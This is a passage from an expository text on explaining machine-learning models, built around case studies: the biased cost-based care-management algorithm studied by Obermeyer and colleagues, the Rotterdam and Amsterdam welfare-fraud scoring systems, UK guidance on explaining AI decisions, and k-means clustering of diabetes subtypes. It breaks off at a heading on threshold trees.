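The second model was a type of commercial software that American health systems use to choose patients for care-management programmes, which offer people with complex illnesses extra help such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such software to about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital. They had its inputs, scores and target, as well as the patients' later health records, a combination that outside researchers rarely get.

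The main sample consisted of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. Every year, the algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to score each patient. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of scores for the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them.

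Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

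The algorithm's target explains the gap. Its developers trained it to predict how much a patient's care would cost in the coming year, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. Care for sicker people costs more on average, but care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. To explain this difference, Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport, work and child care, and to distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors. All the patients had insurance, so lack of coverage does not explain it.

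The researchers' test for bias compares average outcomes at equal scores. For an outcome Y and a score R, an unbiased score satisfies

E[ Y | R, white ] = E[ Y | R, Black ]

where E stands for the average. If Y is health, the algorithm fails badly. If Y is cost, it roughly passes. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. An auditor who checked the predictions only against the target would have found almost nothing wrong.

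To estimate how many people the gap affected, the researchers simulated a different selection. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, stopping when the next two patients to be swapped were equally ill. Among patients above the 97th percentile, the share who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. But the simulation used illnesses recorded in the year that the score was supposed to predict, so no algorithm could have made the same selection in advance.

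A second experiment better indicates what developers could achieve. The researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same kinds of features, still without race, and changed only the target. Avoidable costs were those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3 percent of patients that each model rated highest.

| Target | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
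|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a health system that runs the programme partly to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable target and note that hospitals, academics and government agencies have used it too.

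The manufacturer repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health and cost, which reduced this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who entered the programme. Among people with similar scores, choosing at random would have given 18.3 percent, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9 percent. The difference between the actual share and the random one is small enough to be chance.

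### What a perfect attribution would leave out

Suppose the hospital could divide each predicted cost exactly among the features, which none of the attribution methods tried on the bank's models can guarantee. Suppose also that two patients are equally ill. Last year, one had an operation and saw several specialists, while the other couldn't take time off work and went to the emergency department once. The algorithm predicts costs of $14,000 for the first and $9,000 for the second, and the attribution correctly assigns the $5,000 difference to the operation and the specialist visits.

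The attribution assigns nothing to race because race isn't an input. The amounts for past care also look sensible, since people who received expensive care last year often receive it again. The second patient needed specialists but didn't see any, and the attribution has no entry for that need.

An investigator could average the attributions by race and notice that Black patients lose points for having seen fewer specialists. But judged by cost, those deductions are correct, because the patients do go on to cost less. Only someone who compared the scores with a measure of illness would see a fault. A readable model would have the same limitation. A chart in which past spending predicts future spending would look normal, whereas the asthma chart looked odd to anyone who knew that asthma is dangerous.

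### The evidence each explanation needed

Death was the right outcome to predict for pneumonia patients, but treatment had affected who died. For care management, people chose to predict cost, which was the wrong target. The two problems overlap, because cost also reflects past treatment, and unequal care had reduced it for Black patients. The main practical difference is the remedy. Obermeyer and colleagues could train a new model on a better target because the hospital already held records of illness. The pneumonia team had no such option because every patient in its database had been in hospital.

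Both explanations needed evidence from outside the model. In the pneumonia case, the model contained a readable rule that needed explaining, and doctors explained it from their knowledge of hospital practice. Confirming their explanation would require records of who received intensive care, and finding out who could safely stay at home would require a trial. In the care management case, the researchers needed access to the algorithm's target, health records that the target did not include, and patients' self-reported race.

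The second explanation is much better supported. Obermeyer and colleagues changed the target, kept the rest of the procedure the same and found that a different group of patients ranked highest. This is an intervention in Woodward's sense, applied to the design. Nobody has done the equivalent for asthma, which would mean retraining the pneumonia model on patients who had all received the same care. The target experiment doesn't show why Black patients cost less at the same level of illness. To explain this, Obermeyer and colleagues relied on other research, including a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when they had a Black doctor.

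### Testing the explanations on one patient

A patient might object that all this explains a pattern across thousands of people and not one person's treatment. A small calculation shows how far the objection goes. Take an 82-year-old with pneumonia and asthma. In the additive model, being 82 adds 0.20 to the log-odds. Suppose that the model starts from −2.1, that asthma subtracts 0.3, that all the other findings together subtract 1.3, and that the hospital sends home anyone with a predicted risk below 3 percent. (Only the figure for age comes from the real model.)

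The total is −3.5, a risk of 2.9 percent, so the hospital sends the patient home. Without the asthma term, the total would be −3.2 and the risk 3.9 percent, and the hospital would admit the patient. The asthma term determined the decision, so explaining that term helps explain why the patient was sent home.

For a 40-year-old with the same other findings, age subtracts 0.27 from the score. The risk is 1.9 percent with the asthma term and 2.5 percent without it, and the patient goes home either way. The intensive care that past asthma patients received therefore explains part of this person's score but not the decision to send them home.

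The objection therefore holds for the younger patient but is weaker for the older one. Even for the older patient, the calculation shows only that the term mattered, not that it would have been different if hospitals had treated asthma patients like everyone else.

The same check is easier for care management. Suppose a Black patient with five chronic conditions scores at the 96th percentile and isn't selected automatically. The hospital could run the patient's records through the model trained to predict illness. If the new score is above the 97th percentile, the choice of target explains why the patient wasn't selected automatically. The shares that Obermeyer and colleagues report describe groups, so they can't be used to explain one patient's result. A full explanation would also include the patient's doctor, who could still have recommended the programme.

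### Stand-in targets and past treatment since 2025

More recent research has focused on catching both problems before a hospital relies on a model. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the term label bias for a mismatch between the recorded target and the quantity people care about. That quantity may be impossible to observe, as with true criminal behaviour, or possible but impractical to measure, as with detailed assessments of health needs.

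Better conventional testing would not necessarily help. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a reliable, well-measured quantity. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) similarly warns insurers that predicting a recorded target well does not show that the target represents what people intended to measure.

*RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical models before use, addresses this concern by having testers compare the model's scores with a separate measure of need. Clinicians must accept that measure, and it must not be derived from the training label or drawn from the data that feed the model. The rankings by score and by need should have a correlation of at least 0.70, and no group's scores should be more than 10 percentage points too high or too low for its average need. The accompanying software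 warns users who try to check a model against its own target.

By this standard, the 84 percent reduction in the manufacturer's test is weaker evidence than it looks. The new target included a measure of health, and the researchers judged the result by counting chronic conditions, which is probably much the same measure. A comparison with blood tests, like the one they made for the original algorithm, would be more convincing.

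*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) suggests that such checks can require little data. It applied a tool called AEquity to the same three targets that Obermeyer and colleagues compared. A sample of 1,024 patients, 3 percent of the available data, was enough to identify the least biased target. But a tool like this can only compare targets already recorded in the data.

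Work on past treatment has also shown that a model can harm patients and appear more accurate as a result. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that offers radiotherapy to people with terminal cancer. To avoid overtreatment, the hospital begins to reserve the therapy for patients with a good predicted chance of surviving six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though these tumours respond better to it.

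In a hypothetical example, the two groups are the same size and, when everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 percent of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months, compared with 40 percent of those with fast-growing ones. A model that predicts survival from tumour growth then has an AUC of 0.60. After the hospital stops treating fast-growing tumours, survival in that group falls to 20 percent. The model's AUC rises to 0.71 because the groups now differ more, so someone who monitored only accuracy would consider the model a success.

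van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature, where the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. In the same setting, harm can also make a model look worse. If hospitals sent home pneumonia patients with low predicted risk and more of them died, the model's ranking would deteriorate. Accuracy after deployment therefore can't show whether a model is helping unless one also knows how hospitals treated patients before and how the model changed that.

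*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes how the damage could carry over into later data. Suppose a hospital denies patients a machine that supplies oxygen to the blood if their predicted chance of survival is below 10 percent. If the model puts certain transplant patients in that group, fewer of them may survive because they no longer receive the treatment. Even if the technology improved enough to save them, the hospital's records would not show it.

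*From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) explains why adding treatments to the list of features often fails to fix the problem when treatment continues over time. Doctors choose each treatment in response to the patient's condition, which earlier treatments have already affected. A model can therefore predict recorded outcomes very accurately and still be systematically wrong about what a treatment would do.

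Much of the recent work on stand-in targets uses the 2019 study as its main example, so it is better evidence of how to look for the fault than of how common the fault is today. It also leaves open whether need is the right target. Care-management programmes are supposed to select the people who would benefit most, and Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems assume these are the people with the greatest needs. *Annotation-Assisted Learning of Treatment Policies From Multimodal Electronic Health Records* (2025) warns that patients at higher risk do not necessarily benefit more from treatment. Someone with five well-controlled conditions might gain less from an extra nurse than someone with two neglected ones, but a model that predicts the number of conditions would still rank the first patient higher.

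## Welfare fraud scores in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Journalists have studied two Dutch systems for deciding which welfare recipients to investigate, with access similar to what Obermeyer and colleagues had to the care-management algorithm. Rotterdam used a model too complicated for anyone to read, while Amsterdam deliberately chose a readable one. Enough is now public about both to explain a whole operational system, from the law behind it to the home visits.

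### How Rotterdam picked people

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare benefits. Dutch law requires cities to check periodically that recipients still qualify, and from 2017 Rotterdam used a model it had built with the consultancy Accenture to choose some of the people to check. In 2023, the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published an investigation of the system. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, explains that the city gave the team the code and the trained model but withheld the training records for privacy reasons. The city then accidentally released the records, without names or labels, inside a file of charts.

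The model used 315 features, including age, gender, neighbourhood and about 20 measures of language. Some features were caseworkers' impressions of people, such as comments on their appearance. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), an ethics committee's advice on the system, points out that the model used only whether a free-text note existed, not its content. A compliment and a complaint therefore had the same effect on the score.

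Rotterdam's model was a gradient boosting machine, a sequence of decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of those before it. It had 500 trees, each with up to nine questions. Software added up the trees' results and converted the total into a score between 0 and 1. The city then ranked recipients by score and investigated roughly the top 1,000 in an average year. Some only had to show documents such as bank statements. Others had home visits, in which investigators reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts, large repayment demands or the loss of the benefit. A city employee, not the model, decided after the investigation whether a benefit was lawful.

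To find out what affected the scores, Braun and colleagues scored copies of the records that differed in only one respect. For example, one copy listed everyone as a man and another listed everyone as a woman. This is an intervention in Woodward's sense. Age had the largest effect. Changing it alone raised the average score from 0.45 for the oldest to 0.559 for the youngest. People were 2.2 times as likely to be flagged when every record listed poor Dutch as when every record listed good Dutch.

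The method also separated a feature's own effect from the effects of other features that tend to accompany it. Parents were almost 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the records overall. But when the journalists changed every record to show one child and left everything else the same, the share in the high-risk group rose by a factor of only 1.09. Much of the difference came from other features, such as past relationships.

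The city's own description of the model is less reliable. In its Dutch Algorithm Register entry, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, Rotterdam states that the algorithm did not process information such as age or health. Yet the city's internal evaluations ranked age as by far the most important feature. A recipient who trusted the entry would have wrongly concluded that age did not affect their score.

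Rotterdam also found that the model was only 50 percent better at finding fraud than picking people at random. In a random sample, about 21 percent of recipients had some irregularity. If the 50 percent improvement was measured against that rate, roughly two-thirds of the people the model selected had done nothing wrong.

### Learning from people already under suspicion

The training records covered only people the city had already investigated. Some investigations followed anonymous tips, and others were "theme" investigations of a whole group, such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. The city also investigated random samples and people earlier versions of the model had selected. About half of the people in the records had the label "yes fraud", compared with 21 percent in the random sample.

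Let y = 1 mean that a person's benefit was unlawful, x their features, and s = 1 that the city investigated them. The city wanted to know P(y = 1 | x), the chance of a problem for anyone with those features. A model trained on these records learns the chance among people the city investigated, which is

P(y = 1 | x, s = 1) = P(y = 1 | x) × P(s = 1 | x, y = 1) / P(s = 1 | x)

The fraction at the end measures how much more likely the city was to investigate rule-breakers with those features than people with those features in general. If this fraction differs between two groups, their scores will differ even if they behave identically.

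Braun and colleagues give an example in which tips uncover more fraud than theme investigations do, and the city selects women mainly through tips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 percent of both women and men break the rules, and that investigators find a problem in 60 percent of cases that follow a tip but only 20 percent of theme cases. If 70 percent of the women in the records came from tips and the rest from theme investigations, 48 percent of them have a "yes" label. If the proportions are reversed for men, only 32 percent of them do. The model would learn that women are riskier, and checking it against the same records would appear to confirm this.

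Nobody knows whether something like this happened to women in Rotterdam, because the city did not disclose the labels or which cases came from the random sample. The records were clearly inadequate for young people. A representative set would have included about 880 people under 27, but the city's had 52. The model's most important feature therefore relied on very few young people, many of whom the city may have investigated for unusual reasons.

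Retraining could make such errors worse. Rotterdam built a new model every year from the latest investigations. El Aazani and colleagues warn of a feedback loop, in which a city checks one group too often, finds more problems there and gives the group still higher scores. They recommend continuous random sampling to expose such a loop.

The label was also a problem, because "fraud" in the training data covered any benefit that didn't match the recipient's circumstances, whether or not the recipient had meant to deceive anyone. Recipients must report changes in their finances and living situation, and they can easily forget or misunderstand. A re-examination isn't formally a fraud investigation. Rotterdam's council later asked the city to tell recipients this explicitly, and the city replied that 89 percent of re-examinations in 2023 had found the benefit lawful (Gemeente Rotterdam's *Afdoeningsvoorstel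 motie 'Check de gemeentelijke check'* (2024)).

### One investigation in seven layers

Sara is an invented welfare recipient whose name comes from Braun and colleagues, who gave it to a similar profile. She is a 26-year-old mother of two who has had money problems for 500 days. She ranks 800th on the city's list and gets a letter about an investigation. A full explanation of why she got the letter has at least seven layers.

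| Layer | What it adds to the explanation |
|---|---|
| Features | Her record shows that she is young, a woman, a mother and short of money. |
| Model | 500 trees combined these entries, so the effect of each depended on the others. |
| Selection of training cases | The model learned from people the city had already investigated, very few of them under 27. |
| Label | "Fraud" included honest mistakes. |
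| Threshold | The city took the people at the top of the list, without requiring any minimum chance of a problem. |
| Capacity | It investigated about 1,000 people from the list that year. |
| Policy | The law requires re-examinations, and the city chose to aim some of them at people with high predicted risk. |

A feature attribution covers the first two layers. It could assign shares of the difference between Sara's score and the average score to her age, her children and her debts, taking into account how the trees combined them. The attribution would be the same if the city investigated 500 people a year instead of 1,000, although Sara would then not have been investigated. It also wouldn't show that her age raises her score because of a few dozen old investigations.

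Even the first two layers are hard to explain in a letter. El Aazani and colleagues think that telling someone how many of the trees selected them for their age, and how many for their living arrangements, would be too complicated to be meaningful and nearly impossible to contest. They would prefer a letter saying that the person was selected because their age falls in a certain range and they live with, for example, a housemate. Sara could check that, but she still wouldn't know why the city had picked that age range. The committee accepts that cities would have to justify such choices even if they drew up the profile by hand.

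Capacity made a difference to Sara, because a limit of 500 would have spared her, though a limit of 900 wouldn't. Other layers may not have. Only the city had the records to test the effects of the label and the selection of training cases. To test the selection, it would have to retrain the model on its random sample and see where she ranked. To test the label, it would have to separate deliberate fraud from mistakes and retrain the model.

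Dutch welfare offices investigated recipients' private lives before Rotterdam used an algorithm. In 1984, a welfare office cut the benefits of Albine Grumböck, a divorced mother of three, after a neighbour who worked there secretly recorded visits from a male friend. Grumböck went to court and won, but Dutch investigators kept broad powers to look into people's private lives. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes trace how norms about race and gender entered Dutch welfare practice. They argue that Rotterdam should have recognised the risk of bias from the categories in its data before it used the algorithm.

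Sara might not know there was a score to ask about. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model accounted for 22 percent of Rotterdam's fraud investigations in 2019. WIRED's account, republished by the Pulitzer Center, adds that outside auditors found people had no way to tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. The city put the model on hold in 2021, later tried to develop a better one and gave up.

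Buszydlik and colleagues studied the Rotterdam system with methods from safety engineering, which treat an accident as a failure of the whole organisation rather than of one component. They identified five types of hazard and concluded that several major ones would have remained even if the model had been interpretable. The Amsterdam case is a test of that conclusion.

### Amsterdam's readable model

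Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to screen new welfare applications and select those that deserved investigation, a job that caseworkers did. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw reported the story in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

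Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine, which has a curve for each feature. It is a modern form of the additive model that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. Amsterdam's model had only 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city promised that the algorithm would show which data had led to each flag. One employee would then check the flag, a second would investigate and a third would decide on the benefit.

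Amsterdam's training data, which resembled Rotterdam's in some ways, came from 3,400 past investigations. The label was "investigation worthy", which the city admitted was open to interpretation. More than half of the cases had that label, although caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people. The readable model could therefore learn the caseworkers' past mistakes as easily as an unreadable one.

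Amsterdam tested the first version on applications from 2021 and 2022. Staff reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains how the fairness of that version depended on the measure of fairness used.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
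| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and against Dutch applicants by the fourth. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model also wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones.

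To correct this, the city gave more weight in the training data to Western applicants who had deserved investigation and to non-Western applicants who hadn't, and less to the opposite cases. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared. However, the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, as did a gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that fixing one group's results would not guarantee fairness for others, such as migrant women.

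### What happened in the pilot

In 2023 Amsterdam piloted the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, it flagged more people than caseworkers had and was barely more likely to be right, although internal tests had suggested that it was 20 percent more accurate. It also now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more often than men.

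A more favourable summary on the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model appeared to work better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account of performance is better supported, because they published counts that the city calculated at their request, while the summary gives no figures. Even so, the comparison with the old method is weak. Lighthouse Reports notes that Smart Check replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no current caseworker results to compare it with.

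Smart Check flagged anyone with a score above 0.56, and this low threshold probably explains much of the increase in flags. As with the bank that trained on equal numbers of defaulters and repayers, the training data made the scores too high. If half the training cases deserved investigation but only 7 percent of real applications did, an application with a score of 0.56 would have about a 9 percent chance of deserving investigation, provided the two sets of cases were otherwise alike. Raising the threshold could have fixed this. Rotterdam could not have flagged too many people in this way, because it selected only as many as it planned to investigate.

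Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain. Part of it may have been chance. If the pilot had included 800 women and 800 men, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the women and 66 of the men, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five. With so few cases, it may be fairest to call the difference between women and men inconclusive.

The team wanted about another year to improve the model. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be sure that the model didn't discriminate. By then Amsterdam had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on advice from the consultancy Deloitte. The city could explain any applicant's score feature by feature, but it could not show that the scores were fair or that they improved on the caseworkers' judgement.

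### Did explainability reveal the problem?

The city arguably learned all this because it had insisted on an explainable system. Smart Check's short list of features helped the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their representatives, object to the use of applicants' year of birth, which the city then removed. The council still wanted the project stopped, arguing that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent and that this didn't justify such extensive use of personal data. Because the city released several versions of the model, journalists could also score an invented applicant and see what affected the score.

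But the evidence that led Amsterdam to stop its pilot came from checking flagged applications and counting the mistakes for each group, which the city could also have done with a model made of 500 unreadable trees. Rotterdam says it suspended its model because internal tests found bias it couldn't remove. By then it had used some version of the model for about four years, while Amsterdam tested its model for bias before using it on anyone. That difference in timing seems more important than the type of model.

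Amsterdam applied the same test to its caseworkers, whose reasoning could not be plotted as 15 curves the way the model's could. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often than others. When the city ended the pilot, it went back to relying on caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called that "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials.

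Those are good objections to treating the old process as a safe default, though they don't show that Smart Check was better. De Zwart objected mainly to the policy, so examining the model's curves could not have resolved his objection. He asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied for it.

### The six types in the British guidance

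In May 2020 the Alan Turing Institute and the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published guidance on what organisations should explain. *Explaining decisions made with AI* (Leslie and Briggs, 2021), a workbook based on the guidance, summarises its six types of explanation. Smart Check is a good test of the guidance, though the guidance doesn't apply to Dutch cities.

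| Type | What it covers | What Amsterdam could have told an applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the decision, in plain language | Which features raised the score |
| Responsibility | Who develops and manages the system, and whom to ask for a human review | Which department ran Smart Check and which staff reviewed its flags |
| Data | Which data the decision used, and how | Records of address, housing, income, assets and earlier benefits |
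| Fairness | Steps taken to avoid bias, and whether the person was treated equitably | The reweighting, and the doubtful results of the pilot |
| Safety and performance | Steps taken to make the system accurate, reliable, secure and robust | The tests before the pilot, and the disputed results during it |
| Impact | Steps taken to consider and monitor effects on the person and society | The human rights assessment and the Participation Council's objections |

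Each type includes a process-based explanation, which shows that an organisation designed and ran the system responsibly, and an outcome-based explanation, which clarifies the result in a particular case. The guidance is not a statutory code, so organisations do not break the law merely by departing from it. It predates the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which changed the UK's rules on automated decisions.

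The six types of explanation cover much more than a feature attribution does, and in Rotterdam they would have exposed gaps. Buszydlik and colleagues report that the city's audit office found that nobody had clear responsibility for the whole system, so the city would have struggled to write a responsibility explanation. A thorough data explanation would have had to mention the tips and theme investigations behind the training records.

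The process-based parts are easier to satisfy. Amsterdam consulted experts, tested for bias, corrected what it found and assessed the effects on human rights. It could truthfully have told an applicant whom the model had wrongly flagged that it had taken all these steps. Leslie and Briggs describe the main aim of explaining a decision as justifying it to the person affected, which gives an organisation a reason to dwell on its good procedures. But they also say that the organisation may need to confirm that the actual outcome met the standards it had set. Amsterdam would then have had to tell applicants that it didn't know whether the system treated them fairly.

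None of the six types clearly covers capacity. The guidance partly covers policy elsewhere, where it calls for openness about why organisations use AI for decisions. A city could give Sara all six explanations without mentioning that it investigated about 1,000 people from the list that year and that she was number 800.

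## Diabetes types found by clustering

Researchers looking for new types of a disease have no recorded answers for their models to learn from, because nobody yet knows which type each patient has. The hospitals, the bank and the two Dutch cities had such answers, although some were poor.

Doctors mainly divide diabetes into two types. In type 1, the immune system attacks the cells that produce insulin. Type 2 covers most other patients, who vary widely. Some are fairly lean and produce too little insulin, while others are obese and respond weakly to insulin. In *Novel subgroups of adult-onset diabetes and their association with outcomes* (2018), Ahlqvist, Storm and colleagues used clustering to look for finer divisions that might help doctors identify at diagnosis who needs more treatment.

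### Five groups from six measurements

The main analysis covered 8,980 adults in Scania, in southern Sweden, most of whom had joined a registry within about three months of diagnosis. It used six measurements:

- whether the patient had GAD antibodies, a sign of an immune attack on the insulin-producing cells
- age at diagnosis
- body mass index (BMI)
- HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over the past two to three months
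- HOMA2-B, an estimate of how well the insulin-producing cells work
- HOMA2-IR, an estimate of insulin resistance, meaning how weakly the body responds to insulin

None of these features describes what happened to the patient later. The researchers chose them partly because clinics can obtain them easily and partly because of a theory that people develop diabetes when they can no longer produce the extra insulin that obesity and insulin resistance require. The algorithm received no labels, but the features it received reflected this theory.

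The researchers analysed men and women separately and rescaled each measurement to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. They first used an algorithm that estimates the number of groups. It estimated five for both sexes and put everyone with antibodies into one of them. The researchers then checked the result with k-means. Because k-means does not suit yes-or-no features, they set aside the patients with antibodies and divided the rest into four groups. In that analysis, the blood test for antibodies alone defines the fifth group.

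K-means outputs numbered groups and their centres. The researchers looked at each group's averages and then chose a name.

| Name given in 2018 | Share of patients | Typical members |
|---|---|---|
| Severe autoimmune diabetes | 6.4% | Antibodies, early onset, relatively low BMI, little insulin, high blood sugar |
| Severe insulin-deficient diabetes | 17.5% | Much the same, but without antibodies |
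| Severe insulin-resistant diabetes | 15.3% | High BMI and strong insulin resistance |
| Mild obesity-related diabetes | 21.6% | High BMI without strong insulin resistance |
| Mild age-related diabetes | 39.1% | Older, with only modest disturbances |

The groups later differed in outcomes that were not among the six measurements. Over about four years, the insulin-resistant group developed moderately severe kidney disease at 3.3 times the rate of the age-related group, after adjustment for age and sex. In an older Swedish registry that followed people for about 11 years, the rate of kidney failure was almost five times as high. Early eye damage was most common in the insulin-deficient group. Rates of heart disease and stroke did not differ significantly after adjustment for age and sex.

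The clusters' names imply more than their centres show. "Obesity-related" suggests that obesity caused the disease, but a high average BMI can't show that, and the insulin-resistant group was obese too. A name also describes a cluster's average, and individual members can differ from it. Mori, Herder and colleagues (2026) point out in *Type 2 diabetes subtypes for precision medicine* that some people in the "severe insulin-resistant" group are not severely insulin-resistant.

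The researchers have already changed one of the names, calling the obesity-related group's diabetes "moderate" instead of "mild". Lund University Diabetes Centre's *New research on classification of diabetes identifies high-risk group* reports that they did so because people in the group turned out to have a raised risk of death. The new name didn't require moving any patients to another group. A patient told in 2018 that they had a mild form was given the researchers' interpretation, not a label produced by the algorithm.

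### How k-means draws its groups

K-means tries to minimise the same sum of squared distances to the group centres as it did with the bank's table. It works as follows:

1. Someone chooses the number of groups, k, and the computer picks k starting centres, for instance k random patients.
2. The computer assigns every patient to the nearest centre.
3. It moves each centre to the average of the patients now assigned to it.
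4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until nobody changes group.

Neither step 2 nor step 3 can increase the sum, so the procedure always stops. Depending on where the centres started, it may stop at a grouping that is not the best, so Ahlqvist and colleagues ran it 100 times.

An invented patient was 52 at diagnosis and has a BMI of 34. There are two groups, A, centred at age 40 and BMI 35, and B, centred at age 60 and BMI 27. The squared distance to A's centre is (52 − 40)² + (34 − 35)² = 145, and the squared distance to B's is (52 − 60)² + (34 − 27)² = 113, so the patient joins B.

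In these units, one year of age counts as much as one point of BMI, although ages vary much more than BMIs do. Researchers usually correct for this by dividing each feature by its standard deviation. If the standard deviations are 12 years for age and 4 points for BMI, the squared distances become 1.06 and 3.51, and the same patient joins A.

| | Squared distance to A | Squared distance to B | Difference (positive favours B) |
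|---|---|---|---|
| Age, in years | 144 | 64 | 80 |
| BMI, in points | 1 | 49 | −48 |
| **Total** | **145** | **113** | **32** |
| Age ÷ 12 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| BMI ÷ 4 | 0.06 | 3.06 | −3.00 |
| **Total** | **1.06** | **3.51** | **−2.44** |

(The last total comes from unrounded figures.)

On both scales, age counts toward B and BMI toward A, but age has the larger effect on the first scale and BMI on the second. A doctor who explained the assignment as "because of your BMI" would therefore be right only about the rescaled version.

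This calculation keeps the centres fixed, but rerunning k-means on the rescaled data would move them too. For example, if A had nine members before this patient joined, its centre would shift to age 41.2 and BMI 34.9, which could bring in or push out other patients near the border. A change of scale can therefore alter groups far from this patient.

Dividing each feature by its standard deviation gives the features equal spread, but not necessarily equal medical importance. The choice of features can also give some measurements extra weight. The two HOMA estimates both come from the same pair of blood tests, so *Appraisal of Clinical Explanatory Variables in Subtyping of Type 2 Diabetes* (2025) avoided this redundancy by using the underlying measurements instead. With a supervised model, developers could compare several ways of scaling the features and keep the one that predicted best on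 new patients, but k-means alone provides no such test.

### Explaining why a patient is in a group

The last column of the table is already a feature attribution. Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, extended the idea to more complicated clustering by rewriting k-means as a small neural network. With two groups, the evidence for A is the squared distance to B minus the squared distance to A. The squares of the patient's own values cancel out, which leaves a weighted sum:

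‖x − μ_B‖² − ‖x − μ_A‖² = w·x + b

Here x is the patient's record, and μ_A and μ_B are the centres. The weights w are 2(μ_A − μ_B), and the constant b is ‖μ_B‖² − ‖μ_A‖². If there are more than two groups, the first layer of the network calculates one such sum for each group other than A, and the second layer takes approximately the smallest, because the patient belongs to A only if the smallest sum is positive.

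*Layer-wise relevance propagation*, a method developed for neural networks, can then pass the score back through the layers and divide it among the features. Its simplest rule multiplies each value by its weight. For the invented patient, on the rescaled data, this rule assigns −14.4 to age, +34.0 to BMI and −17.1 to the constant b, which belongs to neither feature. The three amounts add up to the correct score of 2.44, but a doctor could do little with them.

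The problem with the simple rule is that it compares the patient with somebody whose age and BMI are both zero. The table's split is equivalent to a comparison with the point halfway between the centres, at age 50 and BMI 31, so it leaves no remainder. The simple rule would make more sense on data like Ahlqvist's, where zero stands for the average patient. Kauffmann and colleagues also describe rules that use closer reference points.

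Their method is more useful when the groups come from images or text, where nobody could read a table of distances. It can also separate the evidence by rival group, which supplies the foil that a "why" question often leaves out. In a test on handwritten digits, the top of a "3" distinguished it from the group of 5s.

#### Threshold trees

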